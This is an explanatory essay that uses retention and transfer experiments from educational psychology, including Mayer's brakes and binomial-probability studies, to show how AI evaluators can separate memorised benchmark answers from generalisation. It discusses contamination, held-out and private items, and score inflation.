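# Retention and Transfer Tests as a Model for Telling Memorised Benchmark Success from Generalisation in AI

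## Retention, transfer and benchmark scores

Learning scientists use retention tests and transfer tests to find out what someone has learned. A retention test checks whether learners can reproduce or redo a lesson's material in its original form. A transfer test checks whether they can use that material on problems the lesson did not contain. Researchers give both because a class can be good at repeating a lesson but bad at using it.

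People who evaluate artificial intelligence face a similar problem. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may answer a test question correctly because it can solve questions of that sort or because the question and its answer were in its training data, and it gets the same score either way.

### One lesson and two questions

In *The Promise of Multimedia Learning*, the educational psychologist Richard Mayer (2008) explains the difference between retention and transfer with a short lesson on car brakes. The lesson sets out eight steps, from the driver's foot on the pedal to the car stopping, including one in which a piston moves forward in the master cylinder. A retention question asks the student to explain how the braking system works, and the examiner checks the answer for the eight steps. A transfer question asks why a car's brakes might fail.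 The lesson gives no list of faults, so the student has to reason from the mechanism to an answer such as a stuck piston or a hole in a brake line.

Retention questions can ask for recall, as here, or for recognition, where the student picks the right statement out of several or judges a statement true or false. Whether a question tests retention or transfer depends on what the learner has already met, so its wording and format, whether multiple-choice or open, are not enough to tell. If the teacher had ended the lesson by reading out the most common brake faults, for example, the same question about brake failure would have tested retention.

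Transfer also varies in distance, which is how much a new problem differs from the taught one. After the brakes lesson, a question about a motorcycle's hydraulic brakes requires near transfer, because little has changed. A question about how a hydraulic press flattens a steel drum requires more distant transfer. According to the National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000), a review of research for American educators, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed as early as 1913 that transfer depends on how well the elements of the two situations match. Later theories also include what the learner already knows as a factor.

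Mayer imagines three readers of the brakes lesson. Alice skims it, recalls almost none of the steps and can suggest almost no faults. Brenda works hard and recalls many of the steps, but does as poorly as Alice on the problems. Cathy, who sees an animation along with the text, recalls as much as Brenda and also thinks of many possible faults. Mayer calls these outcomes no learning, rote learning and meaningful learning.

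| Learning outcome | Retention | Transfer | What the learner has acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Poor | Poor | No knowledge |
| Rote learning | Good | Poor | Fragments that the learner can repeat but cannot use in new situations |
| Meaningful learning | Good | Good | Knowledge that hangs together |

An examiner needs both tests to tell the three readers apart. Retention scores alone cannot separate Brenda from Cathy, and transfer scores alone cannot separate Alice, who needs to learn the material, from Brenda, who needs to learn it differently. The National Research Council adds that transfer cannot be expected without enough initial learning, so a poor transfer score means little until someone has checked that the student learned the material. The three readers are invented, but experiments with real students have produced Brenda's pattern and Cathy's side by side. Mayer (2011),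 in *Applying the Science of Learning to Undergraduate Science Education*, argues that where teaching aims at meaningful learning, the measures of its success should include transfer.

### How a language model learns

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) outlines the stages in which developers train a language model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, mostly text from the internet, and at each point predicts the next fragment. When the prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to reduce the error. Pretraining takes weeks or months and produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet adapted to a particular use.

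The base model then goes through further training. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a scoring procedure rewards or penalises it, and training makes the rewarded kind of output more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

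Fine-tuning is like showing a student worked solutions, and reinforcement learning is like setting exercises and marking them. Both are forms of teaching, so a problem used in reinforcement learning is not new to the model, even if the model was never given the solution.

### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a set of items on which researchers compare models. Each item is a question or task with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level. Evaluators often report a single number, the share of items the model got right. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes between two things this number might estimate. They are benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on these particular questions,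 and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do across the wider population of similar questions. Most readers of a benchmark score want the generalized figure.

Researchers traditionally use a held-out test set to test for transfer rather than retention. They split a collection of data in two, train each model on one part, and score it on the other. A model that has never seen the held-out items cannot have memorised their answers, so its score should indicate how well it would do on other items of the same kind.

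Even when everyone keeps to the rules, success on test items from the same source as the training data shows only near transfer. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard*, a 2025 position paper, points out that the two sets then contain largely the same kinds of example, and argues for tests in which no item closely resembles anything in the training data. Similarly, a student who practises on the odd-numbered exercises in a chapter shows only near transfer by doing well on an exam made of the even-numbered ones.

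*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that statistical theory calls for locking the test set away. Researchers instead put their test sets on the internet for anyone to download. For years this did surprisingly little harm. Models that ranked high on ImageNet, the central image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s, also ranked high on many other datasets, although their accuracy figures differed. The rankings probably held because the models were all trained from scratch on the same training set, so none was much better prepared than the rest.

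Pretraining on the web ended that equality, because benchmarks are on the web too. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) explains that people copy a new benchmark into code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, and the copies later end up in training data. Restricting access to the original may not prevent this, because the items can still arrive indirectly, for example through distillation, where developers train one model on another's outputs.

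Even inexact copies of test examples in training data can raise benchmark scores. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, cites experiments in which training on masked, reworked or noisy versions of test examples raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same domain. According to the survey, contamination can also enter after pretraining.

Contamination turns a transfer question into a retention question without changing its wording, as the teacher's list of faults did with the question about brake failure. Researchers have deliberately added benchmark items to pretraining data, and *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) concludes from this work that models memorise such items and use them. Here, a familiar item is one that was, or may have been, in the model's training data, and a new item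 is one written so that it cannot have been there.

Some evaluators have tried to restore the secrecy of test items. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that benchmark creators commonly publish one set of items for developers to experiment with and keep another private. NIST (2026) has opened a testing programme in which outside organisations supply datasets that nobody else can see, and developers submit models to be scored on them. The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Secrecy can keep the items themselves out of training, but it doesn't show how much similar material a model has already trained on.

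### Two models with the same score

Two hypothetical models, A and B, both score 90% on a public benchmark of 200 items. An evaluator writes 200 new items on the same topics and at the same difficulty. Model A scores 88% on them and model B scores 55%.

A little algebra shows why the first result could not have predicted the second. Let *r* be the share of benchmark items whose answers a model recalls from training, and let *s* be its rate of success on items that it has to work out. If recall always gives the right answer, and the recalled items are no easier or harder than the others, then

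score on the benchmark = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *s*

This is one equation with two unknowns. A score of 90% fits a model that recalls no answers and solves 90% of the questions (*r* = 0, *s* = 0.9), a model that recalls 90% of the answers and can solve nothing (*r* = 0.9, *s* = 0), and every mixture in between. More questions from the same contaminated source would make the 90% estimate more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about the mixture. The statistical methods for generalized accuracy don't help either, because their wider margins of error account for chance in which questions went into the benchmark, not for a model having studied those questions in advance.

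The score on the new items gives the missing number, *s*, because none of the answers can come from recall. For model B, *s* is 0.55 and the equation gives *r* ≈ 0.78, which means B answered nearly four-fifths of the benchmark from memory. For model A the same calculation gives about 0.17, but that figure is unreliable. With 200 items in each test, chance could easily produce a difference of two points, so A may have recalled nothing. B's drop of 35 points is far too large for chance. The new items are also unlikely to have been much harder than the old ones, since A scored about as well on them.

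A is close to Mayer's meaningful outcome and B leans towards the rote one. Unlike Brenda, though, B solved more than half of the new items, where guessing on four-option questions would give about 25%. Real models are likely to fall somewhere along this scale rather than into one of three categories. Mayer takes good transfer as a sign that a student has built a coherent mental picture of the subject, but A's 88% shows only that it can do new problems of this kind, not how it does them. *The Generalization Spectrum* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the possibilities more finely: a model that passes a benchmark may be repeating its training examples, coping with small changes to them, or using abstractions that still work after large changes, and an overall score mixes these together.

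A teacher who writes a transfer question knows what the lesson contained, but a benchmark author usually does not know what data a model was trained on. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined the practices behind 30 language models and found that only 9 had enough published information for outsiders to judge the overlap between training data and test items. For the other 21, a benchmark author cannot tell which questions test retention and which test transfer.

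## Teaching experiments in which equal recall hid unequal transfer

Psychologists who run teaching experiments avoid the benchmark author's difficulty because they write both the lesson and the test. They can therefore check whether people who recall a lesson equally well can also use it equally well.

The usual design compares two ways of teaching the same content. A researcher writes two versions of a lesson with the same facts and rules and, as far as possible, the same examples, so that neither group does better only because it read more material. A pretest screens out people who already know the subject or lack the skills to follow the lesson, and the researcher randomly assigns the rest to one version or the other. The groups may still differ at the start, but only by chance, which statistical tests take into account. After the lesson, everyone takes the same posttest, with some questions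 close to the lesson and others further from it. The researcher can then check whether the same group does better on both kinds of question.

### Two booklets on binomial probability

Richard Mayer, who later wrote about the brakes lesson, used this design as a doctoral student at the University of Michigan. Mayer (1973), in *Acquisition and Resilience Under Test Stress of Structurally Different Problem Solving Procedures*, taught students to work out the probability of a given number of successes in a given number of trials, such as two sixes in five rolls of a die. The formula is

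P(R, N) = C(N, R) × Pᴿ × (1 − P)ᴺ⁻ᴿ

where N is the number of trials, R is the number of successes and P is the probability of success on any one trial. C(N, R), the number of combinations, is the number of different orders in which R successes can fall among N trials. For one success in four trials, with P = 1/3, there are four possible orders. Each has a probability of 1/3 × (2/3)³ = 8/81, so the answer is 32/81, or about 0.395.

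Mayer wrote two booklets that taught this formula. The formula-first booklet opened with it and explained each symbol as part of a calculation. To find C(N, R), for example, the reader followed eight steps. The meaning-first booklet began with everyday ideas of a trial, an outcome and a success. It showed that two successes in three trials can come in three orders (success-success-failure, success-failure-success and failure-success-success). It gave the full formula only at the end, as a short way of writing "the number of such orders times the probability of each".

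The first experiment had 117 participants, all paid student volunteers. Mayer accepted only those who made no more than three errors on a ten-item pretest on factorials, powers and fractions and who reported no experience with the binomial formula. He randomly assigned them to 13 groups of nine. Six groups read the formula-first booklet, six read the meaning-first booklet and one served as a control. Some groups read only the first two of the four lessons, some read three and some all four. Half of the groups could consult their booklets during the test.

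The posttest had 30 items of five types.

| Type of item | What it requires | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The calculation, in the form the booklet used | N = 4, R = 3 and P = 0.20. Find P(R, N). | 16/625 |
| Transformed | Some algebra before the calculation | P = 3(1 − P), N = 6 and R = N − R. Find Pᴿ × (1 − P)ᴺ⁻ᴿ. | 27/4096 |
| Luchins | Seeing an easy way through a problem that looks complicated | Exactly ten sequences of a certain length contain two successes. Find the length. | 5 |
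| Question | Understanding the variables, without calculating | Does the chance of two sixes depend on whether you roll two dice together or one die twice? | No |
| Unanswerable | Noticing that information is missing or contradictory | How many sequences have as many successes as failures? | No answer, because N is unknown |

Within each type, some items used the letters N, R and P, and others told a story, such as one about drawing peanuts from a barrel that contains some rotten ones. The items also covered three kinds of content: the number of combinations, the probability of one particular sequence (which Mayer calls joint probability), and the full binomial probability.

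The two sets of readers scored about equally on the whole test but did well on different items. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the gap between the groups depends on the kind of item. An F statistic compares such an effect with the variation that chance would produce, and is close to 1 when there is no effect. The numbers in brackets are the degrees of freedom, which reflect how many groups, items and people were in the comparison.

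| Items divided by | Formula-first readers did better on | Meaning-first readers did better on | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Letters and symbols | Stories | F(1, 96) = 14.72 |
| Type | Familiar items | Question and unanswerable items | F(4, 384) = 6.28 |
| Content | Full binomial probability | Combinations and joint probability | F(2, 192) = 10.19 |

If the booklets had no such effect, chance would produce values this large less than once in a thousand experiments. The crossing also rules out the explanation that one booklet just taught more than the other, because its readers should then never have done worse. Mayer concludes that the formula-first readers had learned how the symbols fitted together, while the meaning-first readers had connected them to what they already knew about chance.

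The crossing by content is the hardest of the three to interpret. Mayer counts combinations and joint probability as far transfer, although both booklets taught them, and concedes that the ordering of item types from near to far is partly arbitrary. The crossings by format and type fit the idea of distance better, because a story about peanuts or a question with no answer differs from what the booklets showed.

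The pattern was fairly robust. Mayer and the psychologist James Greeno had already found it in a study published in 1972. In the dissertation, extra lessons raised both groups' scores, but students who had read only two lessons already showed the crossings by format and type. Letting students look things up made little difference. In a second experiment, time pressure lowered scores but left the crossing by format in place, F(1, 96) = 21.55, although the crossing by type was not significant. Eighteen other students, tested two days after the lesson, showed crossings by format and type but no reliable crossing by content.

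Mayer warns against generalising too far from one rule, the binomial formula. It is complicated, looks arbitrary, and can make sense to a learner either as a calculation or as a statement about events. Many other things people learn can't be understood in both ways.

### When recall is equal

In the binomial experiments, the two groups had opposite advantages on near and far items, so the results don't show that they remembered the lesson equally well and differed only in transfer. Even the familiar items had new numbers, so they tested near transfer, and the formula-first readers did better on them. The groups' equal totals don't establish equal recall either, because a total depends on the mix of items. With twenty story problems and ten symbolic ones instead of fifteen of each, the meaning-first readers would probably have scored higher overall.

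Mayer tested recall in a small follow-up. He asked 36 students to write down what their booklet had taught, as if for the next person coming in. Formula-first readers used an average of 168 words and 157 symbols, and meaning-first readers used 247 words and 102 symbols. The totals were similar, but Mayer didn't score how much of the booklet each group recalled correctly. Showing that equal recall hid unequal transfer therefore requires studies that scored retention separately.

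Two old experiments come close to showing equal recall with unequal transfer. The National Research Council describes one that Charles Judd reported in 1908, in which two groups of children threw darts at a target under 12 inches of water. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target is not where it seems to be. One group heard an explanation of this and the other only practised. The two groups were equally accurate at 12 inches. When the experimenters reduced the depth to 4 inches, the children who had heard the explanation did much better, because they could correct their aim for the new depth.

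In the other experiment, the psychologist Max Wertheimer compared two ways of teaching students to find the area of a parallelogram. Some students learned to draw a perpendicular line and apply a memorised formula. Others saw that a triangle cut from one end and moved to the other turns the parallelogram into a rectangle, whose area they could already work out. Both groups did well on ordinary parallelograms. When given unfamiliar shapes, students from the first group answered, "We haven't had that yet," and only the second group could handle these shapes or tell which problems had a solution.

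However, both groups doing well is weaker evidence than both groups doing equally well. A test so easy that nearly everyone gets full marks cannot show a difference between the groups. In Judd's experiment, the two groups at least performed alike on the practised task, which was exactly what they had been taught to do.

In the early 1990s, Mayer and Richard Anderson ran animation experiments that tested recall explicitly. *Animations Need Narrations* (Mayer and Anderson, 1991) reports showing an animation of a bicycle pump to college students who knew little about machines. One group heard the narration while watching, and the other heard it beforehand. The first group did better at solving problems that required reasoning about how the pump works. The two groups' recall of the narration did not differ significantly, according to Childress's *Effects of Animation and Narration on Recall and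 Problem-Solving Performance*.

Their 1992 experiments used pumps and car brakes, and added groups that got only the animation, only the narration, or no lesson. According to Childress, every group that got a lesson recalled more than the group without one, and the differences among the taught groups were not significant. Students who heard the narration along with the animation did better on the problems than every other group. Students who got the animation and narration one after the other did not differ significantly on the problems from those who had no lesson. These students resemble Mayer's fictional Brenda, who remembered the brakes lesson but could not use it.

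Simultaneous narration had a large advantage in this research. *Cognitive Principles of Multimedia Learning* (Moreno and Mayer, 1999) cites a review of ten studies in which students who received words and pictures together produced a median of over 50% more creative solutions to transfer problems than students who received them separately. *Multimedia Learning*, a 2009 textbook, gives a median effect size of 1.31 for simultaneous over successive presentation. This effect size, *d*, is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally regard 0.8 as large. The textbook adds that the effect may weaken when the successive lesson alternates between short segments or when learners control the pace.

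A finding of "not significantly different" means only that the researchers could not rule out chance as the source of whatever difference they saw, which is a likely outcome with small groups. It does not show that recall was equal. Childress, for example, compared narration during, before and after an animation, using the original pump tests and a new lesson on brass instruments. Students recalled an average of 4.33 of ten steps when narration and animation came together, 4.04 when the narration came first and 3.89 when the animation came first. The analysis found no significant difference, but the spread of the scores implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to +1.1 steps for the difference between the first two conditions, if each score is treated as independent. The upper end is more than a quarter of what a typical student recalled. To support a claim of equal recall, a researcher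 would have to decide beforehand the largest difference that would be negligible and then show that the whole interval falls within that limit.

Childress also failed to reproduce the difference in problem-solving. Students in 1992 saw the lessons three times, while Childress's students saw each lesson only once. Each lesson lasted 40 seconds when sound and picture played together, and the narration sometimes cut out for a fraction of a second. Such a short lesson may have taught too little for a difference in understanding to appear, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the 1991 finding always holds.

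In other experiments, better presentation improved recall as well. Patricia Baggett found in 1984 that people remembered more of a film when the voice-over was in step with the picture, or followed it by seven seconds, than with the other timings tested. Moreno and Mayer describe a 1998 study in which students watched an animation about lightning or car brakes. Those who heard the explanation outscored those who read the same words on the screen on both the retention and transfer tests, so a retention test alone would have detected the advantage.

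In *Rethinking Transfer*, Bransford and Schwartz claim only that different kinds of learning experience can look equivalent on memory tests and quite different on transfer tests. The evidence supports this claim, most strongly in the animation experiments, where the gap in transfer was far larger than any gap in recall that the researchers detected. The evidence doesn't show how often equal recall hides a difference in transfer.

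### The dispute over how common transfer is

Psychologists have disagreed for over a century about whether good transfer scores are a normal or a rare result of learning. Around 1900, many educators believed that hard subjects such as Latin trained the mind in general, as exercise strengthens a muscle. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this idea in 1901. In one experiment, which Bransford and Schwartz describe, people estimated the areas of rectangles, practised with feedback, and then estimated the areas of circles and triangles. Little of their improvement carried over to the new shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that there was no general ability to estimate area, and described the mind as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations".

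The National Research Council describes a later case in which K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues trained a college student for more than a year to remember strings of digits. The student could repeat about seven digits at the start and more than 70 by the end. The student knew a great deal about running and had learned to group the digits into race times, so that 3591 became a mile in 3 minutes 59.1 seconds. When tested with letters instead of digits, the student could again repeat only about seven.

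Douglas Detterman sided with Thorndike in 1993, in the opening chapter of *Transfer on Trial*. Detterman argued that most studies find no transfer, that those claiming to find it use very generous criteria, and that transfer is rare and depends on how similar the two situations are. Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of transfer. Detterman defined it as the degree to which people repeat a behaviour in a new situation, and repeating a behaviour is not always a success.

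The water-jar experiments of Abraham and Edith Luchins, after whom Mayer named one of the item types, show why. People had to measure out a given amount of water using three jars. Some first practised on five problems that all yielded to the same method, which was to fill the second jar and then pour off the first jar once and the third jar twice. Then came problems with a shorter solution. With jars holding 23, 49 and 3 units, for example, anyone can get 20 units by filling the first jar and pouring off the third. The National Research Council gives the results for typical participants:

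| Group | Used the practised method | Used the short method | Found no solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who had practised | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Children who had not | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| Adults who had practised | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| Adults who had not | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The adults who had practised carried their method over to the new problems very reliably. By Detterman's definition that is a lot of transfer, but it made them less efficient than people who hadn't practised. Psychologists call this negative transfer. A study that only measures whether the old behaviour reappears will not distinguish using knowledge well from following a habit.

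Detterman also argued that most studies find no transfer. The main reply is that many of the learners in these studies had not learned enough to transfer anything. The best-known example is LOGO, a programming language that the mathematician Seymour Papert promoted in the hope that learning it would make children better at thinking and solving problems in general. In many studies, pupils who had studied LOGO did no better on transfer tests than pupils who had not. But many of the researchers had not checked how well the pupils had learned LOGO, and those who did check often found that the pupils had learned too little. Teaching methods probably contributed. Mayer's 2004 review, *Should There Be a Three-Strikes Rule Against Pure Discovery Learning?*, found that pupils learned and transferred more from LOGO when teachers guided them than when they explored it on their own.

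Later researchers found transfer when they made sure pupils had learned the skill first. David Klahr and Sharon McCoy Carver divided debugging, or finding and fixing errors in a program, into four steps: noticing what had gone wrong, representing the program's structure, locating the error and correcting it. They taught pupils these steps explicitly and told them the steps would help with another task, writing instructions for other people to follow. The pupils' share of correct instructions rose from 33% to 55%. This is good evidence that debugging skills can transfer, but it doesn't show that pupils would have made the connection without the hint.

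Failure to transfer is informative when learners have clearly mastered the material, because weak initial learning cannot explain it. The student who learned to remember 70 digits still remembered letters no better than before. The 1992 students who saw the animation and heard the narration separately remembered about as much as the group that succeeded at transfer.

*Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning* (Pan and Rickard, 2018) provides a larger body of evidence on one teaching method, practice testing. People remember material better after trying to recall it than after restudying it, and Pan and Rickard asked whether this benefit extends to new questions. Their meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier results, covers 122 experiments with 10,382 participants over more than 40 years. In a typical experiment, everyone studies some material, one group then takes a practice test while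 another restudies the material, and both take a final test. Pan and Rickard included only final tests that meaningfully changed the question or the required answer. A change of room or a longer delay alone did not count.

The average effect was *d* = 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.50. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who practised by testing scored higher than about 66% of those who restudied. The benefit varied a lot, though. It carried over best to tests in a different format, questions that required applying or inferring something, medical diagnosis problems and related word cues. It carried over least to tests that swapped cue and answer, parts of the material that the practice test had left out, and problems taught through worked examples.

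Three conditions made transfer more likely: a final test that required the same answer as the practice test, practice that involved more than just producing an answer, and good performance on the practice test itself. The first resembles Thorndike's view that transfer depends on what two situations have in common, and the third is consistent with the LOGO studies. After Pan and Rickard corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results more readily than null ones, they often found no transfer benefit in experiments that met none of the three conditions.

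Since the comparison group had also studied the material, "no benefit" here means that practice testing produced no more transfer than restudying did. People may still have been able to use what they had learned. The meta-analysis is evidence against both the view that transfer almost never happens and the view that it follows automatically from learning. How much transfer to expect depends on what people practised, how well they learned it and how much the new problem shares with the old one. Bransford and Schwartz add that most experiments cut learners off from books, colleagues and feedback, and so may miss transfer that shows up as faster learning later.

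### Design features an AI evaluator could copy

An evaluator who can train models can copy most of this design, and parts of it are easier. Mayer relied on chance to make the groups similar, but an evaluator can start with identical copies of a model. One copy trains on material that presents a rule as a procedure, and another on material with the same facts and examples that explains why the rule works. A third copy that gets neither lesson can serve as the control, like the 1992 students who received no lesson. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so each version of the lesson needs several training runs. Otherwise the evaluator may mistake a lucky run for a better lesson.

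The pretest matters more for models than it did for Mayer's students. Training data drawn from much of the internet almost certainly includes the binomial formula, and an evaluator cannot check for prior exposure by asking the model about its experience, as Mayer did with volunteers. The evaluator can instead give the untrained copy the whole posttest, or teach an invented rule that appears nowhere else.

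Posttest questions taken unchanged from the training material should have their own score. Mayer's familiar items had new numbers, so the binomial experiments could not settle whether recall was equal. The evaluator also needs to state in advance how close two recall scores must be to count as equal, and to avoid recall questions so easy that every model gets full marks. Mayer's grid of types, formats and contents is worth imitating for the transfer items, because varying these features separately lets an evaluator find out which change causes a model to fail. If every story problem also required harder algebra, a low score on stories would not show whether the story or the algebra caused it.

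Mayer also tested students after two, three and four lessons, and an evaluator can do the same by testing copies of a model saved during training. Repeated testing shows whether a difference in transfer appeared early or only after long practice, and it avoids the LOGO researchers' mistake of testing for transfer before the learner has learned much.

The order of the tests also matters. In Childress's experiment, students who took the recall test first remembered 4.65 steps on average, while those who took the problem-solving test first remembered 3.53. That gap was larger than the gap between any two ways of presenting the lesson. An AI model cannot carry anything over from one test to the next if it answers each question in a new session, with no further training and no stored memory of earlier sessions.

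## Why a fixed set of test questions needs a different design

Most evaluators cannot train the models they test, so they cannot use most of Mayer's design. Most of the steps that made the teaching experiments convincing came before the test, when the researchers wrote the lesson and decided who would read it. Evaluators get a finished model and run it on a benchmark that has often been public for years.

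### Assumptions that fail for a released model

Unlike Mayer, who wrote the booklets, the evaluator of a released model doesn't know what the model was trained on, and the developer may not know exactly either. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who removes exact copies of benchmark questions can still leave paraphrases and fragments of solutions behind. Disclosure partly solves the problem. If a developer publishes its training data, or the results of a search for overlap, outsiders can set aside the items known to be in the data, although a search that finds no match for an item doesn't prove that the item is new to the model. Without disclosure, evaluators have to infer what a model was trained on from its behaviour, or write new items after its training data was complete.

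Random assignment is also missing. Mayer's two groups of readers differed only by chance before they opened the booklets, but models are not randomly assigned to training data. Two models on a leaderboard differ in size, data, training methods and release date, and any of these could explain why one does better on new items. An outsider can still randomise the items. For example, a benchmark author who has written 400 questions can toss a coin for each one, publish those that land heads and keep the rest private. If later models do much better on the published questions, publication is the likely reason, because only chance separated the two sets beforehand. Each model is compared with itself, so its size and release date don't explain the gap. The author has to do this before publishing the questions, so it doesn't work for a benchmark that is already entirely public.

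A pretest would require testing the model on the benchmark before it had been trained on any of the items. Some developers release the base model or copies saved during training, and an evaluator can test those. Otherwise, the closest substitute is the developer's previous model. A newer model is usually better trained, but its training data is also more likely to include the items, so a rise from 60% to 80% between generations could come from either. Private items of similar difficulty help separate the two causes. If scores rose by 20 points on the published items and by 8 on the private ones, about 12 points of the rise are specific to the published items. Statisticians call this a difference in differences.

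The statistics change as well, because a released model is only one learner. Mayer's first experiment had 117 volunteers, so its results supported a conclusion about other students. Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 questions correctly. The standard error of its score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 0.021, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 86% to 94%. That interval estimates how well this model would do on other questions of the same kind. It does not apply to other models, even one that the same developer trained by the same recipe from a different random start. Running the same model ten times averages out the randomness in its answers but still tests only one learner.

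Whether testing one model is enough depends on the claim. It is enough for a hospital that wants to know about the model it is choosing. A researcher who claims that a training method produces transfer needs several training runs. Pooling many released models is a weak substitute, since models from the same family are likely to share data and methods. Of the twelve models that Song and colleagues tested, at least three are versions of Qwen and two are versions of Llama.

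Transfer distance is hard to define without a lesson to measure it from. Anyone who has read the brakes lesson can see that a motorcycle's brakes are close to a car's. But when a model's training set is drawn from much of the web, a question that looks original to its author may closely resemble one on an obscure forum. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses this problem in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. She uses Subbarao Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" for cases where a model pieces together an answer from similar questions and answers in its training data, without having the general ability the test is supposed to measure.

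An evaluator can instead measure how far a test question is from a published one. Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They wrote versions that reordered the alphabet or replaced letters with symbols. People solved these about as well as the originals, but GPT-3 and several later GPT models did substantially worse. Those models are now old, but the method can be used on any model. The evaluator knows how far each altered puzzle is from the original, but not how far it is from the training data, since something similar may also be on the web.

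Finally, the questions in one teaching experiment do not affect what later participants are taught. Asking students about bicycle pumps in the animation experiments, for example, had no effect on what later students learned about pumps. A published benchmark item, however, can end up in the next model's training data, so each generation of models tends to be trained on more of a fixed item pool, even if nobody cheats. Test designers can keep their items private or replace them regularly. Replacement helps only if the new items differ in more than names and numbers, because a developer can train a model on the pattern as easily as on the items.

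### Human exams given to machines

A test that is valid for people can be invalid for AI systems, even if its questions are secret, because its design may rely on facts about people. No law student can memorise every published practice question, so examiners can reasonably treat a right answer to an unusual question as a sign of legal reasoning. Mitchell warns that IQ tests, college entrance exams and medical licensing exams rely on similar assumptions, which may not hold for systems with a great capacity for memorisation, approximate retrieval and shortcuts.

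Mitchell's own group found an example with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers asked people and three AI models for both the finished grid and the rule. When they got the grid right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. The models' other correct grids came with rules that were wrong or fitted the examples without using the intended idea, which scoring only the grids would have missed. The models received the colours as numbers from 0 to 9, and some of their rules relied on the size of those numbers, which a person looking at colours could not have done.

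A test can also underestimate what was learned. Psychologists once believed young infants did not know a hidden toy still existed, because the infants did not search for it. Many now think these infants do know, but cannot yet remember or coordinate the steps of a search. A model may likewise fail a new item because the format is awkward, not because it cannot use what it learned.

Other researchers share the concern. Olawale Salaudeen, who helped organise a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), says that evaluators too often attribute human traits to AI systems without a scientific basis. The workshop's organisers still recommend learning from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, which infers a hidden trait from patterns across many tests.

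These warnings are reasons not to call a model a rote learner or say it has a coherent mental picture, but we can still compare its scores on familiar and new items.

### Benchmarks as an exam system

Song and colleagues compare AI benchmarking to "test-oriented education", in which schooling is organised around exams. Benchmark scores influence purchases and investments, so developers have a reason to train for them. A high score then reflects both skill at producing right answers under the exam's rules and the ability the model would still have if it had never seen anything related to the exam.

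Their experiment tries to detect the exam-specific part. One copy of a model, the router, passes a question to another copy, the worker, which sees only the router's message. In the control condition, a single router passes on the question as completely as it can. In the noisy conditions, one to nine routers each delete part of the question, reword it and add irrelevant material, and the worker answers from all their messages together. The paper argues that if the benchmark is clean, damaged questions should not regularly produce better scores than intact ones.

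On the same 100 multiple-choice questions, ten of the twelve models beat their control score with eight noisy routers, and eight models did so with nine noisy routers. The largest gain was 26 points. Song and colleagues think the fragments combine into cues that trigger memories of benchmark-related text.

The gain under noise could come from giving the worker more descriptions of each question. The control used one router and the noisy conditions used up to nine, and one router may keep a detail that another drops. With one router in each condition, only five of the twelve models beat the control. Noise turned 150 right answers wrong and 112 wrong answers right, which is roughly what damage alone would do. With nine routers, 116 right answers became wrong and 180 wrong answers became right. A control with nine faithful routers would show how much of the gain comes from repetition. Without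 it, the results are weak evidence of contamination. The analogy with schools is more useful, because education researchers have measured for decades what happens to scores when a test becomes a target.

### How predictable tests inflate scores

Score inflation is a rise in test scores larger than the rise in the ability the test is meant to measure. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) connects it to Campbell's Law, which holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they will distort the number and the activity it measures. In American schools, test scores can affect teachers' pay, pupils' graduation and a school's reputation.

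Koretz and Béguin describe a test as a collection of performance elements, meaning everything that affects how someone does on it, from knowing a theorem to being used to multiple-choice questions. If the score ζ depends on performance π₁, π₂ and so on across these elements, the test weight of element *i* is

λᵢ = ∂ζ / ∂πᵢ

Each element of performance has a test weight, which is how fast the score rises as performance on that element improves. It also has an inference weight, which is its importance to the ability people want to know about. Scores become inflated when learners improve mainly on elements that count for more in the test than in that ability.

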